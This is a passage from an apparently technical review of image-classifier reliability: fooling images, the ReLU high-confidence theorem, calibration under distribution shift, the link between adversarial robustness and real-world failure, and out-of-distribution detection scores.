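The difference between bugs and features has practical consequences. In a further experiment, Crawford and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameter values at which small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. With an attack budget of 1/255, the method cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64% to 28% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. With a budget of 3/255, it raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The average change needed to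 alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, or about three brightness steps. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, raised that figure to 0.051.

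## Why are networks confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Adversarial examples start from real images, but classifiers can also be highly confident about images that show nothing recognisable and about ordinary photographs from unfamiliar conditions. There is a proof that a common type of network can be highly confident about inputs extremely far from the training data. For milder shifts there are only measurements, and the results differ between models.

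### Images that show nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence, without requiring the images to look like anything. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the best image found so far for each class. The algorithm picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. If the network assigns the mutant a higher probability for some class than it assigned that class's stored image, the mutant replaces that image.

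In one representation of the images, every pixel mutates separately, starting from random noise, so the results look like television static. In the other, a small function computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces symmetry and repeated patterns. This second method can produce recognisable pictures when people choose which images survive, so the method itself doesn't rule them out.

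| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, trained on MNIST | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, trained on MNIST | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was much harder to fool with static, although the search still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Its median confidence on patterned images was similar to its confidence on natural photographs, so a threshold low enough to accept most natural photographs would also accept many patterned images. Following the gradient of a class's probability, instead of mutating images at random, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

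Many of the patterned images contain part of the object they are supposed to show, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball" image. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns what separates the classes from each other, and doesn't need to learn what a whole member of each class looks like. Red stitching is excellent evidence for a baseball if the picture must show one of 1,000 known things, which was true of every training image but isn't true of the evolved images.

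Adding a class for fooling images and retraining did not solve the problem on MNIST. After 15 rounds, evolutionary search still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern method into the new class. It had apparently learned the style of one image generator, which may not help against images made in another way.

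All of these images came from a deliberate search, so they can't show how often a network is confident about meaningless input that nobody has optimised. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured networks' confidence on smoothed random noise. A CIFAR-10 network averaged 82.5% confidence on the noise and 94.9% on real test images. An MNIST network averaged only 46.3% on noise.

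### A proof for inputs far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that many networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, inevitably become very confident once the input is far enough from the training data. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and in each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

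Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that each one contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region can therefore never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that last region, the logit of class k is

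f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the region's weights for the class and a_k is the constant. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over any other class l is α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l), which grows in proportion to α. The softmax confidence is

p_k = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−lead over l)], summed over all other classes l

As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1.

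With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)). This equals 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The training data doesn't support the higher figures, which come from extending a straight line beyond the data that determined its slope.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. Convolutions, residual connections, average and max pooling and "leaky" ReLUs all qualify. Transformers do not, because their attention layers multiply quantities computed from the input by each other.
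- No two classes may have identical weights in a region, since their logits would then stay a fixed distance apart. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.
- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope.
- The input space must be unbounded.

The last condition matters most for images. A mid-grey pixel can only double before it is white, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images. Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. After they moved the scaled images back into the permitted range, 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 images still received more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in such an image are at their maximum,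 so it is close to a blank white square. These results come from a few networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them for others.

### Why rescaling or rejecting does not remove the effect

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed it as a step to apply after training. It divides all the logits by one constant, the temperature T, before the softmax:

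p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the answer. In the earlier example of a cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, setting T = 2 reduces the confidence from 84% to 63%.

Far from the data, temperature scaling only delays the problem. With T = 2, the lead falls from 0.5α to 0.25α, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at α = 20 instead of α = 10. At any fixed temperature, the lead still grows without limit. Abstaining when confidence is low fails for the same reason. With a threshold of 0.99 and no temperature scaling, the system in the example accepts every input beyond α = 9.2.

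Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), where x_l is a training point and γ sets how fast the term fades with distance. Far from all the training points every term is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that all the probabilities lie within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

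r² ≥ (1/γ) · log[A / log(1 + Kε)]

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For ten classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.2 is enough to keep every probability between 9% and 11%. Low confidence far from the data is therefore possible for a classifier, but Goodfellow and colleagues' failed attempts to train deep networks of this type show why it isn't an easy replacement.

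### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues instead tried to lower the confidence of ordinary networks within the range of valid images. In their simpler method, CEDA, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises the highest class probability on them. The stronger version, ACET, first uses an attack to change each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel value to raise the network's confidence, then penalises the confidence on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks.

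| Images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

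ACET worked very well on noise and didn't harm accuracy. Its test error was 8.4%, against 8.9% for normal training. It also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which it had never used in training. But it made no useful difference on photographs of unfamiliar objects or classrooms, which are the more likely inputs in practice. The gains carried over better for a network trained on house numbers, whose confidence on classroom photographs fell from 72.2% to 14.8%. This may be because classrooms look much less like house numbers than like CIFAR-10 photographs.

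The theorem still holds after this training, because the network still uses ReLUs. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. When the researchers moved the scaled images back into the valid range, however, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to zero on CIFAR-100.

### Other measures of uncertainty

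The maximum softmax probability may be a poor score, and a better one might reflect how far an input is from the training data. In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà examined four scores for ReLU classifiers: the maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across several networks, and mutual information, which measures the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between networks. The networks can be separately trained members of an ensemble or versions of one network made by dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units on each run.

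Ulmer and Cinà let a single input feature grow without limit and keep the others fixed. This fits medical records better than images, since one laboratory value may be extreme while the rest of the record looks normal. Each network again ends up in one region, where its logits go to plus or minus infinity. The softmax saturates, so all four scores settle at fixed values. The proof assumes that every logit depends on every feature in each network's final region. Under one further condition, a single network's confidence tends to 1.

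The combined scores of several networks can stop changing with distance from the training data and still flag an unfamiliar input. Suppose that ten networks all become certain. If they choose the same class, their average confidence is 100% and their disagreement is zero. If five choose one class and five another, the average stays at 50%, and a threshold would flag the input. The theorem allows both outcomes because it proves only that the scores eventually stop responding to distance, not that they always miss unfamiliar inputs.

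Experiments therefore have to establish how much the networks disagree. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble. The pattern was less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. They leave open whether the results extend to categorical features, which can't grow without limit, and to the many newer networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

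### How calibration breaks down under milder shifts

A blurred photograph or a scan from a new machine is far from the limit these theorems describe. For such inputs, researchers compare confidence with accuracy directly, usually using the expected calibration error.

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a standard concern in 2017. Work in 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated, but a 110-layer network tested in the 2017 study was far too confident on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. Its calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a less accurate five-layer network of an older design.

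"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" explains overconfidence through the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose. Greater depth and width, less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network) were all associated with poorer calibration, though the paper does not claim that they caused it.

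Temperature scaling corrected most of this. Guo and colleagues chose T by minimising the same loss on held-out images, which took a fraction of a second. The calibration error of the 110-layer network fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ImageNet network from 5.5% to 1.9%. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that future images would come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Temperature scaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the confidence scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

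In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on inputs unlike their training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, with every method they tested. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low for small shifts but much higher for large ones. On an advertising dataset with randomly replaced categories, temperature scaling made the predicted probabilities worse. Ensembles did best under shift on most tasks, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

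Suppose a network's average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 90%. Raising the temperature slightly closes the gap. If blur then cuts the accuracy to 50% but the average confidence only to 80%, the gap is 30 points. The temperature was set using inputs without blur, so it doesn't account for this new gap.

### Current vision models

Some newer models break the historical pattern of overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones and found that the recent models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer.

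Under shift, the comparison reversed. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test images, the calibration error of the recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. This brings an underconfident model closer to correct calibration and moves an overconfident one further from it. The recent models' calibration error fell because the shift partly offset their underconfidence, which doesn't mean they became better at recognising their own mistakes.

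Correcting a model's confidence on ordinary images can worsen its calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it also removed the underconfidence that would have offset overconfidence when the inputs later shifted. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the calibration error by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of image corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest, compared with the unscaled model.

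The robustness of the recent models did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with classification error, as it does in older networks. They therefore attribute the earlier robustness to training on huge numbers of similar images, not to the design of the networks. If they are right, web photographs labeled "shifted" may still be similar to the images these models were trained on.

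Pretraining looked more helpful in a wider study. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners and new staining protocols for tissue samples. Classifiers that started from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch.

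For single models, the most reliable correction was to fit the temperature on the usual held-out images plus about a tenth as many unrelated texture photographs. This helped even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures, but it often worsened calibration on familiar data. For ensembles, adding the textures tended to do harm, and the best approach was to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. The general advice to "calibrate the model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of data the model will be used on.

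Large shifts from the training data still produce very large calibration errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 55% for uncorrected ImageNet classifiers on sketches of the same objects. The paper's new method often brought this below 15%, but still well above the 4% to 10% that Guo and colleagues found typical of uncorrected networks on familiar data.

The most detailed recent measurements come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 16 encoders and four classification datasets.

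| Test images | Moderate (level 3 of 5) | Severe (level 5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error was 3% to 4% for the main groups of encoders. Under the heaviest cloud, calibration error ranged from 32% to 82%, almost always because confidence was too high. Cloud that heavy covers the whole image, so low accuracy is expected, but confidence should have fallen with accuracy.

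Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were no better calibrated on clean data than those pretrained on everyday photographs, and they became more overconfident under shift. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite and aerial encoders' features changed less when the image was corrupted. The similarity between clean and corrupted features, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, was about 0.82 for these encoders and 0.61 for the others. Pretraining may have produced features that barely respond to disturbances, so the classifier receives nearly the same input and gives nearly the same confidence even after the useful information has gone. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. The mechanism differs from the one in the ReLU theorem, where the logits grow as the input moves far from the training data.

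Testing calibration on clean images gave little help in choosing an encoder, because the resulting ranking had almost no relation to the ranking under moderate cloud (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Temperature scaling and ensembles did not fix the calibration. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible functions, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers on models for satellite images and found that none reported a calibration measure.

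They conclude that abstention can't work around such confident errors. One of their tests drops only the least confident 10% of answers, which is too few to settle this. If only 15% of all answers are right, even a perfect confidence score could raise the accuracy of the remaining 90% to no more than 17%. The large calibration errors are stronger evidence. Two of the encoders, Clay and TerraMind, had errors of about 70% under the heaviest cloud. An encoder with that error and the average accuracy of 15% has an average confidence of about 85%. However its scores are spread, a threshold of 50% would accept at least 70% of its answers, and most of those would be wrong.

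## Does weakness under attack predict failure on ordinary unfamiliar inputs?

Heavy cloud makes satellite-image classifiers confidently wrong without any attacker. Adversarial examples, in which an invisible change defeats a network, don't show how common such errors are. They prove that a wrong answer exists close to a familiar input, but people who rely on a classifier need to know how often it is wrong on inputs that nobody selected, such as images from a new scanner or a foggy morning.

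Let E be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong. An attack on a familiar input x estimates d(x, E), the distance from x to the nearest error. A failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from some distribution q falls in E. The distance can be tiny while the probability is almost zero, if the errors near x take up almost no space. Inferring one from the other requires assumptions about the size and shape of E and about where ordinary inputs fall.

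### The case against the inference

The low-probability "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues proposed would be hard to find by random sampling. Adversarial changes of size 0.058 made one of their digit networks wrong every time, but random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

Later work measures this second property directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of an input x with correct label y as the probability that the network f still answers correctly after a random change δ of limited size:

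PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y]

In a comparison of 229 models on seven datasets, training against attacks usually improved resistance to both random and deliberate changes, but training aimed at random changes did much less against deliberate ones. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a 2021 method aimed at random changes that improved resistance to them but left resistance to deliberate changes near zero.

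Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that small changes represent what real attackers do. They argued that most papers on defences had studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but doesn't have to keep changes to the video invisible, because viewers will put up with cropping or a re-filmed television screen.

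Their analysis of who moves first is more relevant to everyday failure. If an attacker fixes a procedure before seeing the defender's model, the procedure defines a distribution of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. An attacker who sees the model first can search for inputs it still gets wrong. Ordinary distribution shift, such as fog, resembles the fixed procedure because it doesn't adapt to the model's weak points.

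### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The strongest argument for a link starts from random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Take a correctly classified image and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

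d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that only the part of the noise pointing straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are.

Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n for n input values, or 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A 1% error rate on the noisy copies therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer than a typical copy. With three input values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

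This also explains much of the result of the digit experiment. A root-mean-square change of 0.058 over 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of about 1.6. If the boundary were flat, noise with σ = 0.1 would have to reach 16 standard deviations in one particular direction to cross it, which practically never happens. Random sampling would miss the errors even if they filled the whole region beyond the boundary, so its failure to find them is not evidence that they sit in small pockets.

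Real networks follow the linear rule fairly closely. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that produced 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find, and most test images lay near the predicted line. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network label a panda a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The rule predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

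Even where the rule holds exactly, an adversarial example alone does not determine the failure rate. In the table, the nearest error stays at 0.23 and only the noise changes.

| Noise per pixel value (σ) | Typical length of the noise | Noisy copies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 12% |

A model with a given weakness under attack could misclassify two images in a million or one in eight. The rate depends on how noisy the images are in practice, which an attack can't measure.

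### What the theorem covers

The linear rule is an approximation for neural networks, but Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for every classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as before, but the distance is now measured from the noisy copies instead of the clean image.

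Suppose a network is right about every input within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything farther away. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image farther than 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is again 1%. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, roughly 25 times as far as the linear rule predicts. Ford and colleagues also found a real exception, an MNIST network that adversarial training had made more resistant to small changes but no better in noise.

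The theorem also shows only that frequent errors imply nearby ones, while people usually want to infer the reverse. For that purpose, it gives just an upper bound on the error rate. If the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is d, the error rate in that noise is at most Φ(−d/σ). A shorter distance raises this bound, but the actual error rate may be far below it. Attacks may also miss the nearest errors, in which case the measured distance would be too large and the calculated bound could be too low.

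Gaussian noise is also only one way for an input to be unfamiliar. On images with the heaviest loss of contrast, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for a normally trained one. An ImageNet network they trained on noisy images got 57% right under severe noise, but only 10% on the same kind of noisy images saved as compressed JPEGs. In one case its answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. The compression was not designed to fool the network, and few people would notice the difference.

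### Photographs that need no alteration

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for failures among unaltered photographs. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran them through two versions of the classifier ResNet-50. They discarded a picture if either version labelled any of ten crops correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each confusion between classes could appear and picked clear, unambiguous images by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

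A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of these photographs correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The graduate students who built the dataset estimated their own accuracy at about 90%. Networks that were not used to select the photographs also did poorly. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, got about 2% right, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer with a quite different design, got 28.2%. Many errors came from background cues, such as predicting a shovel because there was snow. In frames of one swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

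This closes part of the gap, since it shows that ordinary cameras produce inputs that many networks get wrong. The 98% error rate is not a rate of everyday failure, because Hendrycks and colleagues had discarded the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 (11%) passed the filter, and kept 80. The 11% is closer to an everyday rate, but it leaves out many errors, because the filter removed a picture if ResNet-50 got even one crop of it right. Some of the labels, which the website's users supplied, may also be wrong.

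Not all of these errors are silent, because the filter required low confidence in the right class, and a model can meet that condition while having low confidence in every class. A companion set, ImageNet-O, is a closer test of silent failure. It contains 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen because ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to one of those classes.

ImageNet-A is also tied to ResNet-50, the network used to select its images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Earlier models lost less accuracy on unfiltered test sets, but later models closed those gaps far more slowly.

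### Does resistance to attacks carry over?

If attacks and ordinary shift exposed one common weakness, networks that resist attacks should also cope better with unfamiliar photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 ImageNet models. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, since better models tend to do better everywhere. Their measure, effective robustness, is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

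where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach. A model with ρ = 0 has gained nothing beyond its accuracy.

On ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. However, on sets of similar video frames, where the score depends on the worst frame, adversarially trained models did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than their standard accuracy predicted. Their standard accuracy was so much lower that the ResNet-50 versions still scored below their normally trained counterparts, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points of effective robustness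 and beat its normally trained counterpart by 5.7 points.

Those models are now old, but a newer comparison of 326 ImageNet models also found no significant correlation between resistance to attacks and resistance to either corruptions or changes of visual domain (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*). The table shows two of the study's matched comparisons. The last three columns give the share of clean accuracy that each network keeps.

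| Training | Clean accuracy | Kept under attack | Kept under corruption | Kept in other visual domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 12% | 66% | 60% |
| Adversarial, matched designs | 74% | 52% | 62% | 63% |
| Standard, another set of designs | 79% | 12% | 50% | 52% |
| A1 recipe, matched designs | 80% | 47% | 6% | 31% |

Adversarial training more than quadrupled the share of accuracy kept under attack, but made no statistically significant difference to the shares kept under corruption or in other domains. A1, a long training recipe with strong data augmentation and no attacks, raised resistance to attacks almost as much, but robustness to corruption and to other domains fell steeply. The 6% is so low for networks with 80% clean accuracy that someone should replicate it before drawing conclusions from it.

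Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* and reached a more negative conclusion. Within the same network design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most shifted datasets. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because adversarially trained models keep a similar share of their clean accuracy but have lower clean accuracy to begin with. Multiplying the averages in the table by clean accuracy gives roughly 54% on corrupted images for standard training and 46% for adversarial training. In other domains, the figures are about 49% and 47%.

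The answer also depends on which shift is tested. Hesse and colleagues' other domains are renditions, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and images with altered textures, which favour networks that rely on shape. Adversarial training increases this reliance, so these tests may make it look better than tests on photographs from a new camera or hospital would.

Robustness may carry over more readily from one ordinary shift to another. Jeon, Choi and colleagues evaluated more than 100,000 models in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) and found that models that cope better with one shift tend to cope better with others. The shifts included unseen domains and misleading correlations in the training data. Their result doesn't concern attacks, and it conflicts with Taori and colleagues' finding that performance on synthetic tests predicts little about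 performance on natural ones.

### Why the connection is loose

Non-robust features are predictive patterns that an attacker can reverse. By definition, they are fragile only against deliberate changes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that they need not be fragile under other shifts. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might survive blurring that destroys a visible detail.

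Training against attacks can also make a network rely more on a misleading feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a linear classifier with two features. One always indicates the label, like a bird's body, and the other only tends to accompany it, like water in the background. When the background is easier to separate, training on attacked data can increase the classifier's reliance on it, which lowers accuracy for birds against unusual backgrounds. When the body is easier to separate, or the background is only moderately misleading, training on attacks that limit the change to each input value can help instead. The experiments use synthetic data, but they may explain why results differ between datasets.

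Adversarial training also trains a classifier to give stable answers only within a small distance of natural images, and does not directly constrain where class boundaries lie beyond that. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classifiers outside this range with 1,008 images from an image generator. They optimised each image until two attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers gave different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on images made to target it.

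That figure had to average 50%, because the two targeted classifiers always disagree and so exactly one of them matches any given human answer. But a classifier with human-like boundaries would still have done clearly better than the others, and none of the four did. On the same images, 17 attack-resistant models that were not used in the optimisation agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. More robust models were not significantly closer to people. These images also came from a search for disagreement, so 67% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs.

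### What follows for a deployed system

A single adversarial example refutes a guarantee that no change within a given limit alters the answer on that input. If the wrong answer also passes the system's confidence check, the example refutes a guarantee against silent failure. This is direct evidence of danger for a system with real attackers, such as a malware filter. If the system has no attackers, the example removes a reason to trust it but does not show that it fails often.

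If the decision boundary is roughly flat, a model's error rate on noisy inputs can be used to predict how close the nearest errors probably are. A filtered collection such as ImageNet-A can show that failures occur naturally and that different networks fail on the same images. A model's rank on an attack benchmark is poor evidence of its rank on photographs from a new source.

Estimating a failure rate requires labelled cases drawn from the setting where people will use the system, without selection for difficulty. A few hundred can be enough. If 300 such cases contain no silent failures, a true rate of 1% or more is unlikely, because at a rate of 1%, 300 cases would contain no silent failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

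## Can a detector flag unfamiliar inputs and likely errors?

A labelled sample can show how often a system fails, but not which future answers will be wrong. That requires a detector. Researchers have developed out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors to flag inputs from outside the training distribution, and failure detectors to flag wrong answers. A score that works well for one purpose can work poorly for the other.

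### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 450 of 9,000 images from a familiar scanner and 400 of 1,000 images from a new one. A perfect OOD detector flags all the images from the new scanner and nothing else. It catches 400 errors but misses the other 450, and it also flags 600 correctly classified images. Its AUROC is 1 for recognising unfamiliar images but only 0.70 for recognising errors.

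Jaeger and colleagues criticise research on OOD detection for confusing the detection of unfamiliar inputs with the detection of likely errors. Most papers in the field say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a score separates one dataset from another. This test rewards a score for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. It also requires someone to decide what counts as unfamiliar. That is easy when a classifier of apes and bears receives a picture of a house number, but harder when it receives an ape of a breed missing from the training set. It is usually easier to decide whether the classifier's label is correct.

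The tasks are closest under new-class shift, where every unfamiliar input leads to a wrong answer.

### Four scores and how they work

Each of the following scores comes from a different family of methods. They all work on an already trained classifier, and a higher score means the input looks more familiar.

The maximum softmax probability is the usual confidence score:

s(x) = max_k p_k

It falls only when the network is torn between known classes, and in ReLU networks it tends to 1 far from the training data.

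The energy score, which dates from 2020, uses the logits before softmax:

s(x) = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The energy is the negative of this number, so an input with low energy counts as familiar. Unlike softmax confidence, the number depends on the overall level of the logits. It is 4.2 for logits of 4, 2 and 1, and −0.8 for logits of −1, −3 and −4, although the softmax confidence is 84% in both cases.

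Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features e(x), the list of numbers in the last layer before the logits. It measures how far they lie from the centre of the nearest class:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 in the first feature adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 100.

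Nearest-neighbour distance compares the input with individual training examples:

s(x) = −‖e(x) − e⁽ᵏ⁾‖₂

where e⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest feature vector in the training set. This score doesn't assume that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud, but the system has to store the training features and search through them.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

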